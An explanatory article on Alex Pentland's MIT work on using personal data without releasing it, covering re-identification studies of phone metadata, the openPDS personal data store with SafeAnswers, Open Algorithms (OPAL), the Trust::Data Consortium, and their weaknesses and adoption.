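# Alex Pentland's designs for using personal data without releasing it: openPDS, Open Algorithms (OPAL) and the Trust::Data framework

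## The problem of sharing personal data, and how Pentland's group came to it

Alex "Sandy" Pentland is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies human behaviour through the digital records people leave behind. From about 2009, he and his colleagues argued that companies, governments and researchers could get useful answers from these records without receiving a copy of them. This led to two designs. openPDS is software for a personal data store, which holds one person's data under that person's control and runs other people's queries on it. Open Algorithms (OPAL) applies the same idea to the databases of companies and public agencies. Approved code runs where the data is stored, and only an answer is sent back. An MIT group called the Trust::Data Consortium added proposals on identity, consent, auditing and legal rules.

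The records at issue are mostly metadata, which cover behaviour such as locations, call logs and web searches rather than the content of messages. In *Reality Mining of Mobile Communications*, written for a World Economic Forum report, Pentland (2009) described how analysts could use them to predict traffic jams from the GPS readings of drivers' phones, measure how many people were moving into a city's slums, or spot the unusual movements that accompany an outbreak of disease. One of his charts compared the diversity of communication in British regions with an index of deprivation, and he thought governments could find troubled districts more readily this way than through a census. He also mentioned that governments in countries such as India were using phone records to track terrorists, and warned that the same tools could make George Orwell's all-controlling state a reality.

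### Why removing names is not enough

The traditional safeguard is to replace names, addresses and phone numbers with a random number. It fails because the remaining data can be as distinctive as a name. Anyone who knows a few facts about a person from another source can search for the one record that matches and then read the rest of it, which is called re-identification. *openPDS* (de Montjoye, Shmueli and colleagues, 2014) collects several examples. One researcher matched an anonymous medical database with a list of voters and found the health record of the governor of Massachusetts. Some of the roughly 650,000 people behind twenty million AOL web searches could be identified because they had searched for themselves. Film ratings on a public website were enough to re-identify people in a Netflix data set.

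The best-known result on phone data came from Pentland's own group. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, then his graduate student, worked with César Hidalgo, Michel Verleysen and Vincent Blondel on the records of 1.5 million phone users in a small European country, and published the study in *Scientific Reports* in 2013. The data covered fifteen months in 2006 and 2007, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Unique in the crowd*. They were already fairly crude, showing only which antenna a phone had connected to and in which hour, and each phone was identified by a random number that nothing linked to its owner, according to MIT News' *How hard is it to 'de-anonymize' cellphone data?*

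The team drew a representative sample of these traces, picked points at random from each one, and counted how many it took before no other trace in the database matched. Each point placed someone within a couple of hundred yards of a transmitter at some time during a given hour, which a few posts on Twitter might well reveal. Four points were enough for 95 percent of the traces, and the hardest case needed eleven. Even when times were given only to within fifteen hours, or places only to within a group of fifteen neighbouring antennas, half the people were still unique.

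These figures measure how many people are unique in the data, which the researchers call unicity. They do not mean that the team put names to 95 percent of the users. To identify someone, an attacker still needs the four outside facts and some reason to think the target is in the data set, though neither is much of an obstacle with a phone company's customer list. Better blurring is unlikely to fix the problem, because the detail that makes the data useful also identifies people. Luis Bettencourt of the Santa Fe Institute told MIT News that the uniqueness of people's paths through a city is exactly what analysts of phone data want to learn about.

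Critics reasonably objected that 1.5 million people is a small population, and that in a data set covering a large country many people would share the same four points. The privacy researcher Khaled El Emam estimated that only about 1 percent of traces would be unique in a set of some 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested the objection in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*. They used three months of a million people's call detail records, the billing logs in which a phone company notes who contacted whom, when, and through which antenna. Three known points were enough to single out 98 percent of people in a sample of 100,000, and still 93 percent in the full million. Four points singled out 98 percent of the million.

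To go beyond a million they needed a model. Theirs uses the times of the week when people are active, how strongly they favour a few places, how many records each person generates, and the map of antennas. It reproduced the measured decline, and for 60 million people it gave an estimate of 93 percent unique with four points. They also proved a floor that does not depend on the model. Write ε(N) for the unique share among N people. If people's traces are independent draws from one common distribution, ε falls as N grows, but ever more gently, so a straight line continued from the measured end of the curve must lie below the curve itself:

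ε(N) ≥ ε(N′) + (N − N′) · ε′(N′)

where N′ is a size for which there are measurements and ε′ is the slope there. For 60 million people this floor is 22 percent with four points and 87 percent with five.

Of the two estimates, 22 and 93 percent, only the lower has been proved, and it is still more than four times the 5 percent risk that the United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts. But El Emam's method did badly on real data. It assumes that everyone who is not unique matches exactly one other person perfectly. When Farzanehfar and colleagues used it to extrapolate from 200,000 people to a million, with two known points, it gave 30 percent, while the true figure was about 70. The share varies from place to place. In Shenzhen, China, *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* put it at nearly 75 percent with four points and found little increase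 with more. At any plausible value in this range, it would be unsafe to give the file to a stranger.

### Three other kinds of protection

Computer scientists had been working on stronger methods than deleting names, and three of them come up repeatedly in the group's writings.

A table has *k-anonymity* when every record matches at least k − 1 others on the details an outsider might know. The publisher achieves this by deleting values or making them coarser, for instance by replacing a birth date with an age band.

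*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much including or leaving out any one person's data can change a published answer. The holder of the data usually meets this limit by adding random noise to each answer. Adding more noise increases privacy but makes the answer less accurate.

*Secure multiparty computation* is cryptography that lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. For example, two banks could count their shared customers without exchanging customer lists. It hides only the inputs, so the result can still reveal private information about someone.

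De Montjoye and his co-authors objected that k-anonymity suits tables with few columns. A location trace has many points, almost any combination of which is unique, so the publisher would have to delete or blur most of the data to make people look alike. They also objected that anonymisation methods in general assume someone cleans a database and publishes it once, while researchers come back with new questions and phone apps need current data. Two releases that are each safe alone may expose a person when someone joins them, and they found that the extensions for repeated releases could handle only a few kinds. They concluded that it was better to answer questions about the data than to release copies of it. Differential privacy also works by answering questions, but its inventors designed it for a central database about many people, and openPDS was to hold one person's data.

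### The New Deal on Data

The group's legal and political ideas came before its technical ones. In the 2009 chapter, Pentland called for a "new deal on data", whose first step was to give people ownership of the data about them. He took his definition of ownership from English common law, which he summarised as the rights of possession, use and disposal.

Possession meant that a company should treat a person's data as a Swiss bank treats an account. The customer opens it, anonymously if possible, and can take the contents away at any time. The right over use gave the owner full control. Companies could use the data only if people opted in, and would have to explain the terms in plain language and regularly remind people that they could leave. Anyone unhappy with a company's conduct could withdraw all of their data. Disposal meant that the owner could destroy the data or move them elsewhere.

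Pentland used "ownership" to mean a set of powers over data that another party usually holds, much like a depositor's powers over money in a bank. He did not claim that the law already treated data as property. He was interested in markets where people might trade their data for money or services, and did not mean that they should keep the data to themselves. He called ownership a minimum and added that policy should also encourage the pooling of massive amounts of anonymous data for the common good, for example to detect epidemics early. He feared about equally that companies would lock the data away and that governments would use them while denying the public any chance to check the conclusions.

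The bank comparison is attractive but imperfect. A phone call involves two people, and Pentland did not explain which of them may withdraw the record of it. Withdrawn money leaves the bank, but a company cannot easily recover copies of a file it has passed on, so the right to remove everything is worth most when nobody has made copies. The added principle relied on anonymity, a safeguard that the phone study from his own laboratory would badly weaken four years later. openPDS and OPAL therefore look like an attempt to keep both halves of the New Deal, individual control and public benefit, after its original safeguard had failed.

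Influential people heard about the New Deal from the beginning. In a separate account of its background, Pentland recalled persuading the World Economic Forum to start a years-long conversation among the heads of technology, wireless and financial firms, American and EU regulators, and non-governmental organisations. The openPDS paper adopted the Forum's definition of ownership, with the same three rights.

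### From Kerberos to Trust::Data

The institutional history begins with Kerberos, a security protocol first developed at MIT that computers on a network use to check that users are who they say they are. MIT launched a consortium to maintain and promote Kerberos on 27 September 2007, according to MIT News. By 2011, Oracle, Red Hat, NTT, Microsoft and Fidelity Investments had seats on its advisory board. The consortium then widened its work to digital identity and became the MIT Kerberos and Internet Trust Consortium, or KIT. It held its annual conference under that name in October 2013.

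Pentland's group published openPDS in July 2014, with two field studies under way or complete. KIT ended soon afterwards. In an undated letter on the website of the MIT Kerberos Consortium, Pentland and John Charles, MIT's vice president for information systems, told members that MIT would pay to maintain Kerberos itself and would retire the KIT name. Research on identity and privacy would move to a new "MIT Internet Trust Consortium". ConsortiumInfo.org, an online directory of standards bodies, dates the change to 2015 in its entry *MIT Kerberos and Internet Trust Consortium (KIT) (founded in 2007)* (2018), and calls the successor the Trust::Data Consortium. The entry gives the same web address as the letter, so this is almost certainly the same body under a new name.

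OPAL was part of the programme by August 2016, when Pentland, Shrier and colleagues (2016) sent recommendations to President Obama's commission on cybersecurity. *Towards an Internet of Trusted Data* described OPAL as an MIT idea developed with French support, and as a simplified, easy-to-deploy version of Enigma, a more ambitious MIT project for computing on data that stay encrypted throughout. Partners later tried OPAL on phone records in Senegal and Colombia.

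Pentland founded the Trust::Data Consortium, which was part of MIT Connection Science, a research initiative he also led. Sources differ slightly on who ran the consortium. An undated biography at Fudan University lists Pentland as founder and director, while Business of Government lists Thomas Hardjono as director. Hardjono had earlier been executive director of the Kerberos Consortium for more than five years. MIT Press Direct lists him as technology director of Trust::Data, which may be the most exact description. David Shrier also helped lead the consortium, according to eWeek's *MIT Helping to Define New Model to Restore Trust in Cyber-Security* (2017).

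The consortium's membership is less clear. The directory's entry *TRUST::DATA CONSORTIUM* (2018) mentions MIT researchers and "business participants" but names none of them. Executives from AT&T, IBM, MasterCard and Qualcomm, and officials from the US Treasury and Commerce departments, attended a workshop at MIT in July 2016 and helped shape the recommendations to the commission, but their attendance doesn't show that they joined the consortium. The old Kerberos sponsors did not automatically become members either.

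The consortium meant to produce specifications, open-source software, tools and documentation for digital identity, for tracing where data come from, and for transactions that keep private data private, according to a description reproduced in LittleSis' *MIT Connection Science*. Wladawsky-Berger, a fellow of Connection Science, described the goal on his blog in April 2018 as a secure network of trusted data on the internet, with OPAL as its way of sharing information.

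It is unclear how far the consortium got or whether it still exists. eWeek reported in November 2017 that the framework was still a work in progress. In February 2019, Klein (2019) wrote in *Q&A with Sandy Pentland* that the consortium had built and demonstrated pilot versions of systems in which credit unions would store their members' data. She was writing for an MIT initiative that Pentland co-led, so this is the group's own account. The directory lists the consortium as active, but nobody has updated that entry since 16 March 2018. Later mentions are mostly lines in biographies, which are poor evidence that the consortium is still operating.

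### One book, two editions

Hardjono, Shrier and Pentland gathered the group's ideas in an edited volume that exists in two versions with nearly the same title. The first, *Trust::Data: A New Framework for Identity and Data Sharing*, appeared in autumn 2016. Wladawsky-Berger's *Toward a Trusted Framework for Identity and Data Sharing* (2016) credited its publication to MIT Connection Science. The imprint was Visionary Future, Shrier's venture studio, and GetSmarter's *Towards the Internet of Trusted Data* (2016) referred readers to Visionary Future for the full book. The book's first chapter had the same title and subject as the August submission to the cybersecurity commission.

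MIT Press published the second version, *Trusted Data*, on 12 November 2019 as a 400-page "revised and expanded edition", again edited by Hardjono, Shrier and Pentland (2019). Schweitzer Online's *Trusted Data, revised and expanded edition* lists thirteen chapters in three parts, on architecture, policy and current topics, and two appendices. The old opening chapter is now the second, after "Trust in Digital Societies", and Hardjono (2021), in *Decentralized data infrastructures for the new digital economy*, cites it as pages 15 to 40.

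The other new chapters are probably in the third part, though this is partly an inference. That part covers fairness in decisions made by algorithms, personal data after the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, the accounting of social capital, and a digital currency called Tradecoin. The publisher's description of the 2016 book, which AbeBooks carries, mentions fraud, identity theft, data breaches and access to services. The 2019 description adds protection against bias and unfairness, which supports the inference. A reference to "chapter 1" is ambiguous without the year, since the two books open with different chapters.

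## openPDS and SafeAnswers: answering questions inside a personal data store

openPDS gathers the metadata from a person's phone and online services into one database. Owners can run it on their own server or have a company host it. SafeAnswers is the part of openPDS that runs a service's code inside the store and sends out only the result. To explain it, de Montjoye and colleagues invented a service called PersonalizedMusic, which chooses the next song for each listener.

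The listener first installs the service's module, a small program that PersonalizedMusic's developers have written to run inside the store. An approval screen shows the question the module will answer, some possible answers, and the sensors it uses. If the listener accepts, each choice of song goes like this:

1. PersonalizedMusic sends a request to the listener's store.
2. The front end, which handles all contact with the outside, passes the request to the module.
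3. The module runs in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps a program away from the rest of the machine. There it reads the raw metadata that the listener allowed it to use.
4. It picks a song and gives the title to the front end.
5. The front end checks the answer and sends it to PersonalizedMusic.

The service receives a title but none of the records behind it. De Montjoye told MIT News that the music service Pandora, for example, needs only a summary of a listener's taste and the last ten songs, and could send code to work out the summary inside the store. Developers usually collect far more data than they need because they can't tell in advance what will be useful. openPDS also keeps the extra data, but a developer who wants it has to ask the owner.

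All the modules share a CouchDB database, which stores each record as a document under a key. The front end treats every app as a user with its own permissions, and a module can read only the data sources it has listed. CouchDB can also limit access by the type of data, the time of collection or the time of the request. All traffic travels over encrypted connections.

Some of this was unfinished in 2014. The approval screen was a mockup, as was a second screen showing how many requests each app had sent per day. The team was still adding fields for declaring a module's permissions, so that the software could enforce them and show them to the owner before installation.

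### Anonymisation or security?

According to de Montjoye and colleagues, SafeAnswers turns a hard anonymisation problem into "a more tractable security one". Anonymising a data set requires guessing what outsiders already know and what they will later do with the data. The owner of a personal data store instead has to control which code reads the data and what leaves the store, and engineers have good tools for this, including permissions, sandboxes and encryption.

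This is convincing for the raw data but less so for the answers. The team defined safe answers as the exact information needed to provide the service, but information a service needs can still be harmful to release. A delivery service, for example, needs a home address. PersonalizedMusic also knows whose store it is querying, so it can link anything an answer reveals to a known customer. Somebody still has to work out what a service could infer from the answers, which is much of what made anonymisation hard.

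Differential privacy hides one person's contribution to a total or an average from a central database. The openPDS paper points out that a personal store protects one person, and the answer has to depend on that person. A song recommendation that would be nearly the same for anyone is useless. SafeAnswers therefore protects people by removing detail, for instance by giving an app the name of a city instead of a stream of GPS readings.

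SafeAnswers sets no mathematical limit on how much its answers can reveal in total, so answers that are harmless individually may be harmful together. With differential privacy, the holder of the data can calculate how much a whole series of answers might reveal about someone. Research on differential privacy still tended to assume a central database, according to *Improving Data Minimization through Decentralized Data Architectures* (2023), which suggested using new, decentralised forms of it in personal data stores.

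### Counting across many stores

Some questions are about a group. In the paper's example, a company called CouponInc wants to know how many of its users are near a certain shop, so that it can send them a special coupon. It sends out a function and a list of the personal data stores to include. Each data store computes a 1 if its owner is in the area and a 0 if not. The data stores then add these numbers using secure multiparty computation, exchanging only masked messages, and CouponInc receives the total.

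The authors did not specify a protocol, but a simple one shows how masking can work. Suppose Alice and Carol are near the shop and Bob is not. Each pair of stores agrees on a secret random number, say 57 for Alice and Bob, 23 for Alice and Carol, and 88 for Bob and Carol. One store in the pair adds the number to its answer and the other subtracts it:

Alice: 1 + 57 + 23 = 81

Bob: 0 − 57 + 88 = 31

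Carol: 1 − 23 − 88 = −110

The results add up to 2 because each random number is added once and subtracted once. CouponInc cannot tell from the 81 whether Alice is near the shop. Practical versions use much larger numbers and wrap around at a fixed limit, so the masked figure gives no hint of her answer.

The total can still reveal one person's answer. CouponInc supplies the list of stores, so it could request the total once with Alice's store on the list and once without it, then subtract. The method also scales poorly if every store has to interact with every other, since 10,000 stores make about 50 million pairs. De Montjoye and colleagues pointed to newer techniques that avoid this problem, but reported no trial of the group version.

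They gave no measured running costs for single stores either. Every request must travel to the store and back, and they accepted that this delay might make openPDS impractical for quick calculations. They suggested working out some answers in advance and keeping copies nearby. They expected the delay to matter less for long calculations, and thought openPDS might even be faster for these because many stores can work at the same time.

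### What the field studies measured

The team reported two field studies. One used smartphones to follow people with post-traumatic stress disorder or depression, and a comparison group, for a month. The researchers wanted to see whether changes in speech, movement, sleep and social contact could reproduce the clinical diagnoses.

De Montjoye and colleagues' evidence on openPDS itself is "focus-group" feedback from 21 people, 15 men and 6 women. They considered the deployment a success because 17 of them (81 percent) said they would use the system in their personal lives. With so small a group, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 60 to 92 percent. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated their comfort with the data collection at 4 and the importance of being able to delete data at 4.1. They were generally comfortable letting their doctor or mental health specialist see their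 individual data, less so with friends and possibly family, and significantly more comfortable when the data were anonymous.

Place, Blanch-Hartigan and colleagues (2017) found a less favorable response in a later phone-sensing study of the same two disorders, which may not have used openPDS. Average comfort scores for sharing individual data with physicians, mental health providers and medical researchers were only 3.03 to 3.25.

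The other field study was the Mobile Territorial Lab in Trento, in northern Italy, which had enrolled 70 young parents when the openPDS paper appeared. Telecom Italia (2012) had announced it as a collaboration with Pentland's research group at MIT and several other partners. Families with young children joined and then recruited their acquaintances. Participants received a phone that logged their calls, text messages and locations, but not the content of the calls or messages. In return, they got a monthly credit for calls and data. *The Mobile Territorial Lab* (Centellegher, De Nadai and colleagues, 2016) described the first two years, in which more than 100 parents took part.

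The openPDS website, run by the MIT Media Lab, lists the Trento lab among its users. But participants managed their data with My Data Store, which the Trento lab's own researchers designed. It showed people their records in tables, maps and charts, and let them keep data private, share them anonymously, or share them with some demographic details attached. Because these options control data sharing and involve no code that computes an answer inside the store, the Trento results are better evidence about people's wish for control than about SafeAnswers.

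*My Data Store* (Lepri and Leonardi, 2014) reports a trial of the tool with 63 participants. In the preliminary results, participants became more aware of their personal data and saw the tool as useful.

In a six-week experiment in late 2013, described in *Money Walks*, Staiano, Oliver and colleagues (2014) asked 60 of the participants to bid each day to sell pieces of information from the day before. The lowest bidder sold the item to the lab and was paid the second-lowest bid. Participants had a reason to bid honestly because the winner's own bid did not set the price. The median bid was €3 for location, €2 for calls and for app use, and €1 for the fact that they had taken photos. Participants also refused to sell location more often than anything else.

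At the end, they ranked five parties by how much they would trust each with their data. Out of a maximum of 1, they gave themselves 0.997, banks 0.537, telecoms companies 0.513, government 0.49 and insurers 0.46. This strongly supports a store under personal control, but MIT News reported that the early trials of openPDS kept the data in the cloud.

The bids are less encouraging for SafeAnswers, because people may not feel that a summary of their movements is much safer to sell than the movements themselves. Participants asked about as much for the number of places they had visited, or the distance they had travelled, as for an exact address and time. Staiano and colleagues found no significant difference, though a study of 60 people could have missed one. For apps, participants did ask less for a simple count than for the details.

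All these results concern attitudes. Neither field study reported an attempt to break into a store or to reconstruct someone's raw data from the answers, so there is no measurement of how much SafeAnswers leaks.

### How a store can leak

De Montjoye and colleagues acknowledged the design's weaknesses, starting with a risk from apps that follow the rules. A store holds only its owner's data, so it can't determine whether an answer is common or would single that person out. They hoped to use the formula from their 2013 phone study, which predicts how unique people are from the coarseness of the data and the number of facts an attacker knows, but it would first need to be extended beyond location traces.

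Answers that are harmless alone can also be revealing together. MIT News described a navigation app that may ask for either the nearest subway stop or the nearest parking garage. By asking for both, it can locate the user more precisely than the user intended. A series of yes-or-no answers can also reveal a user's location. A square city 50 kilometres across contains a million squares with sides of 50 metres. An app that could choose which area to ask about would need only twenty questions to find the user's square, provided the user stayed put.

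The authors borrowed three possible remedies from research on databases:

- The store could join its past answers into one table and test whether the table reveals too much. An exact calculation becomes impractical with three or more releases, but an approximate method exists.
- It could refuse dangerous questions, although a refusal may itself tell an attacker something.
- It could add noise to its answers, which some services could not accept.

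De Montjoye told MIT News that developers would have to create safeguards for each application, and that the effect of some combinations might not be obvious at first. He thought the system would be "a huge improvement" even if it was not completely safe. That is fair if the alternative is handing over the raw data, but the system's safety would depend heavily on whoever designs the safeguards.

Other apps will break the rules on purpose, by asking too often or by pooling their answers with other apps. The openPDS paper suggests using software to detect unusual behaviour, such as an app that used to request a location in short bursts three times a day and now requests it every minute. Stores could also warn each other about bad services. A store might give only restricted or noisy answers to a service with a middling reputation, and block one whose rating suddenly drops. The paper acknowledges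 that some services would behave well until people trusted them, and that others would return under a new name to escape a bad record. A patient attacker that never changes its pattern of requests would be even harder to catch.

A dishonest module may be able to leak data without extra questions. If PersonalizedMusic's module can read the listener's location, its developers could use each song title as a code for a neighbourhood, and the front end would see only an ordinary title. To prevent this, someone has to inspect the module's code. The openPDS paper lists automatic or semi-automatic checking of what modules do as a challenge for future research.

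Finally, an attacker could take over the machine that hosts the store, steal the owner's login, or rent space on the same physical computer. As defences, the paper suggests stronger separation between customers' virtual machines and encryption of the stored data, including methods that allow calculation on encrypted data. It also suggests that many different stores on many machines might be harder to attack than one central database. This would probably limit the number of victims in a single break-in, but the break-in could expose more about each victim, because openPDS brings together data that different companies used to hold separately.

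The working protections were access control, sandboxes and encrypted connections. The rest were only proposals, including every defence against combined answers, excessive questions and collusion.

### Why few people use personal data stores

openPDS also needed users. De Montjoye and colleagues called this a chicken-and-egg problem, since people wait for services that work with a store and services wait for people who have one. They hoped that public anger over government and corporate data collection, together with political support for data ownership, would break the deadlock. They also had something to offer developers. A new music app normally knows nothing about its first users, while a store might already contain a long history for it to draw on.

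Two years earlier, Narayanan, Barocas and colleagues had explained in *A Critical Look at Decentralized Personal Data Architectures* (2012) why they expected such projects to struggle. In the late 1990s, companies known as infomediaries had offered to hold consumers' data and negotiate with businesses on their behalf, but nearly all the excitement about them had faded within about five years. Newer projects were making many of the same promises.

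They thought designs failed most often because nobody had an economic incentive to take on the roles the designs required. Central services spread the costs of hosting, development and security over many users. They can also detect fraud and spam more easily because they see everyone's data together. Personal stores require their owners to make more decisions and often to install software, which non-experts may set up insecurely.

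Their deeper objection was that control over data is not the same as privacy. Someone who rents a server from Amazon has more control than a Facebook user, but Amazon will still hand over the data if a court orders it. For complete control, people would need a machine in their own home, audited software, trusted hardware, and the skill to maintain it all. Even then, they could not control what a recipient did with data they had shared.

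SafeAnswers helps with the last of these problems, because a company that receives only a song title has much less to misuse. The group version could also recover some of the statistics that a central service can easily compute. The economic objection is harder to answer. A start-up may welcome access to a user's existing history, but an established company already has its own and would be giving up data it might want later. Narayanan and colleagues advised designers to offer advantages besides privacy, since people rarely choose a product for privacy alone, and to support regulation as well as build technology.

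Later evidence suggests that they were largely right about adoption. Fallatah, Barhamgi and Perera (2023), in *Personal Data Stores (PDS)*, found that platforms were still in the early stages of development and followed no common technical standards. They also worried that managing access and consent would burden owners, especially those with little technical skill. *Improving Data Minimization through Decentralized Data Architectures* described adoption until then as "lackluster".

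Researchers working on privacy in connected devices made little use of the stores either. *A Systematic Review on Privacy-Aware IoT Personal Data Stores* (Pinto, Donta and colleagues, 2024) selected 49 studies and found only two that used a personal data store to solve a privacy problem. Both relied on Solid, a project started by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web. A count of papers is only indirect evidence of public use, but it gives no sign of the large-scale deployment that openPDS's designers had hoped for.

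The Trento lab has ended, according to Fondazione Bruno Kessler (2021), one of its partners. But 28DIGITAL, a European innovation organisation, reported that Telecom Italia tested a cloud version of My Data Store in a commercial trial with Unicoop Tirreno, a retailer with nearly a million affiliated customers. The retailer used it to give customers the data from its loyalty programme, and hoped this would improve its reputation and customer loyalty. At least one company therefore had a business reason to take part, which Narayanan and colleagues had found missing from many earlier projects.

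## Open Algorithms: approved code, signed requests, audit logs and legal rules

openPDS protected one person's data in one person's store. Most personal data sit in the databases of banks, phone companies, hospitals and governments, and Open Algorithms applies the same idea there. Hardjono and Pentland (2017), in *Open Algorithms for Identity Federation*, set out its principles:

- The algorithm travels to the data, and the repository runs it there.
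- Raw data never leave the repository and stay under their owner's control.
- The data provider publishes only vetted algorithms, which it has checked for bias, discrimination and privacy violations.
- The repository returns only safe answers, which may mean only totals and averages. It releases identifying information about people only with their consent.
- Organisations that form a network vet algorithms together and accept a common set of legal rules.
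- People must explicitly consent before a repository includes their data in a calculation, and they can withdraw that consent.
- Data stay spread over many stores of any size, including personal data stores.

An earlier list was stricter about encryption. In *Identity, Trust & Data*, their slides for a June 2016 workshop, Hardjono and Pentland (2016) wanted data to stay encrypted at all times, even during computation. By 2017 they treated computing on encrypted data as a technique that needed more development. A repository could therefore run an algorithm on readable data, and everyone involved had to trust the repository's operator.

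### A loan application, step by step

Suppose a woman applies for a car loan, and the lender wants evidence of her income and spending over the past five years. Hardjono and Pentland (2019), in *Data Cooperatives*, used a similar example and noted that American lenders usually get this information from credit-reporting companies such as Equifax. With OPAL, her bank could instead offer an algorithm that counts the months in which she earned more than she spent. Under the 2017 protocol, the request would go like this:

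1. The bank publishes a template for the algorithm. It contains a description, an identification number, the repository it is meant for, the layout of the data it reads, and details such as the price. The bank or the algorithm's author signs it digitally, so that the lender can check where it came from.
2. The lender uses the template to write an "OPAL contract", which is a small data file naming the algorithm it wants. The lender signs the file and sends it to the bank, with payment if necessary.
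3. The bank checks the signature and the lender's identity, then runs the algorithm on its own records.
4. The bank puts the result, say 54 months out of 60, into a response file, signs it and sends it back. The response can also state which data the bank used, when it ran the algorithm, and how long the answer remains valid.

The lender receives only one number, whereas bank statements would also have shown where the applicant shops, which doctor she sees and whom she sends money to. The signatures make it hard for the lender to deny having asked or for the bank to deny its answer, but they do not guarantee that the answer is correct. If the applicant has a second account elsewhere, the bank may sign a misleading figure in good faith.

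The number also describes her alone, so it doesn't protect her privacy as an average over many people could. The 2019 paper makes aggregate answers the default and requires a person's "affirmative and fully informed consent" for an individual one. But it also lets the lender keep asking questions until satisfied. With enough narrow questions, a lender could reconstruct much of a bank statement, and someone who needs a car may not feel free to refuse consent.

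### Who approves the code?

This design relies heavily on vetting, but Hardjono and Pentland described the vetting only in outline. They left "algorithm" undefined so that each network could choose its own language and format. This flexibility is useful, but a simple count, a credit score and a machine-learning model carry different risks, and a check designed for one may miss the risks of another.

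OPAL's designers suggested that each repository could train a model on its data and give the trained model to the querier. They thought this would respect the OPAL principles because the querier would not see the raw data. However, trained models can memorise parts of their training data and later reveal them, so a reviewer would have to test the finished model as well as read the code.

The 2017 paper makes the data provider, or all the members jointly in a network, responsible for vetting algorithms. It does not specify which tests to run, what counts as passing, or when to retest. The provider may also have a financial reason to be lenient, because the paper envisages fees for running algorithms. It also proposes paying the people the data describes, perhaps pennies or less.

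If the code were published, an outsider might notice a flaw that the provider had missed or ignored. In their August 2016 submission to the US cybersecurity commission, Pentland and colleagues wanted experts to study the algorithms openly and several computers on the network to keep signed copies that the public could verify. As with openPDS, though, even perfect vetting of each algorithm would not show what several answers reveal together. The 2017 design lets a repository refuse to answer when it detects a series of related queries, but gives no method for detecting them.

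### Consent to a calculation

Under OPAL, people approve a particular calculation on their data. With ordinary data sharing, they normally allow another organisation to receive a copy and have to trust it not to use that copy for something else. The OPAL consent notice should identify the algorithm, the data set, the organisation holding the data and the querier, and explain in plain language how the querier may use the result.

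To manage these permissions, Hardjono and Pentland chose User-Managed Access, a protocol Hardjono had helped write. It extends OAuth, the standard people use to let an app read their online calendar, for example. The loan applicant would set her rules in advance on a consent server. After choosing an algorithm, the lender would ask this server for a consent token, a signed file confirming her permission. The lender would then sign the token and its request together and send them to the bank.

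This spares her from approving every request, but her general rules may allow calculations she never thought about. She also has to understand what she is approving, which may be harder for a credit model than for a count of months. If she later withdraws consent, the bank can stop running the algorithm, but she cannot take back answers the lender already has.

User-Managed Access also covers companies that basic OAuth does not. If the lender uses software hosted by another firm, that firm may be able to read the questions and answers that pass through it. The protocol requires the firm to identify itself and accept the terms separately. This gives the applicant a legal claim if the firm misuses the information, but does not physically prevent misuse.

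### Connecting several repositories

A lender might want answers about a loan applicant from a bank, a phone company and an employer. In a network of repositories, a gateway can receive the request, forward it to the right members, collect their answers and return them together. The company that handles the applicant's login could also pass on the request and relay the signed answers. Any member can decline to respond.

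Wladawsky-Berger (2022) argued that such a network was necessary for checking identities because the relevant details are scattered among institutions that, for competitive and legal reasons, will not release their data. He expected that using more sources would catch more fraud and identity theft and raise fewer false alarms.

However, a gateway that only collects answers cannot run calculations that combine the underlying records. It can report that an applicant has a steady income and has kept the same phone number for years, but not whether people who travel more also spend more, because that requires matching each person's phone records with their bank records. Hardjono and Pentland expected some of the most valuable results to come from combining data in this way.

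### What matching logs can prove

The August 2016 submission also proposed a way to check how organisations had used data. The querier and the repository would each log their requests and the data they exchanged, then compute a hash of their own log, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character changes. Identical logs produce identical hashes. The parties would record the hashes on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers so that no single member can secretly rewrite it. Pentland and colleagues preferred hashes because putting complete logs on a blockchain would be inefficient.

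Suppose the lender denies having made a second query in March. The bank can produce its March log and recompute its hash. If the result matches the hashes both parties posted at the time, the bank has not changed its log since, and the lender almost certainly had an identical one. If the two posted hashes differed, the ledger shows that the parties' logs differed but not which one was wrong. The signed request and response could settle that.

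The method fails if both parties cheat by leaving the same query out of their logs, because the hashes will still match. An employee who copies the bank's database onto a drive makes no query, so neither log will show the theft. Matching hashes also do not prove that the bank ran the approved code on the right records. An independent gateway with its own log would make it harder to hide a query, but would not solve the other two problems.

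To protect privacy, only the querier and the repository could audit the hashes, so the loan applicant could not use them to see who had asked about her. The 2017 paper set a more ambitious goal, that people should be able to see what data a repository held and who was using their data. In MIT IDE's *How to Create a Social Contract for the Digital World*, Pentland pointed to Estonia, where continuous audits track data use and citizens know who requests their records. In 2021, Hardjono still listed continuous auditing, with verifiable evidence for the people concerned, as a goal for future systems.

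### Four phases towards Enigma

Pentland and colleagues placed the matching logs in the first of four phases, in which a repository would answer only fixed queries built into its software and return only statistics. In the second phase, which is essentially the OPAL of the 2017 paper, queriers could run vetted scripts, perhaps written in Python or a limited version of the database language SQL.

The third phase would add secure multiparty computation among a few repositories, perhaps three. Each would still keep its own data in readable form. They would answer only simple questions fixed in advance, because the team first wanted to measure how much computing power and network capacity the method needed.

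In the fourth phase, no repository would hold a complete copy of the data. Secret sharing would split each item into pieces, called shares, and store them on different computers. Recovering the item would require a minimum number of shares.

A straight line can show how this works. Suppose someone earns 1,200 a month. The software picks a random slope, say 300, and gives three computers the heights of the line 1,200 + 300x at x = 1, 2 and 3. A second person earns 2,000, and the software uses the line 2,000 − 500x:

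| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First income | 1,500 | 1,800 | 2,100 |
| Second income | 1,500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Sum of the shares | 3,000 | 2,800 | 2,600 |

Any two computers could combine their shares of the first income, draw the line and read off 1,200 at x = 0. One computer has only a single point, which fits any number of lines. To find the total income, each computer adds its own two shares. The sums lie on the line 3,200 − 200x, so the total is 3,200, and no computer has seen either income. Real systems use wrap-around arithmetic, as with the masked answers in openPDS. Multiplication is also possible but takes more work.

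The intended end point was MIT's Enigma. A library catalogue's description of the 2019 MIT Connection Science and Engineering book calls Enigma a higher-security architecture built on OPAL. Moving to it would mean dropping the rule that data never leave their repository, because secret shares of the data would be spread across a network. In exchange, a dishonest employee at one organisation would have no readable database to steal. The data would still be at risk if enough computers holding shares worked together. Someone would also still have to vet the algorithms, because secret sharing does not make the final answer safe.

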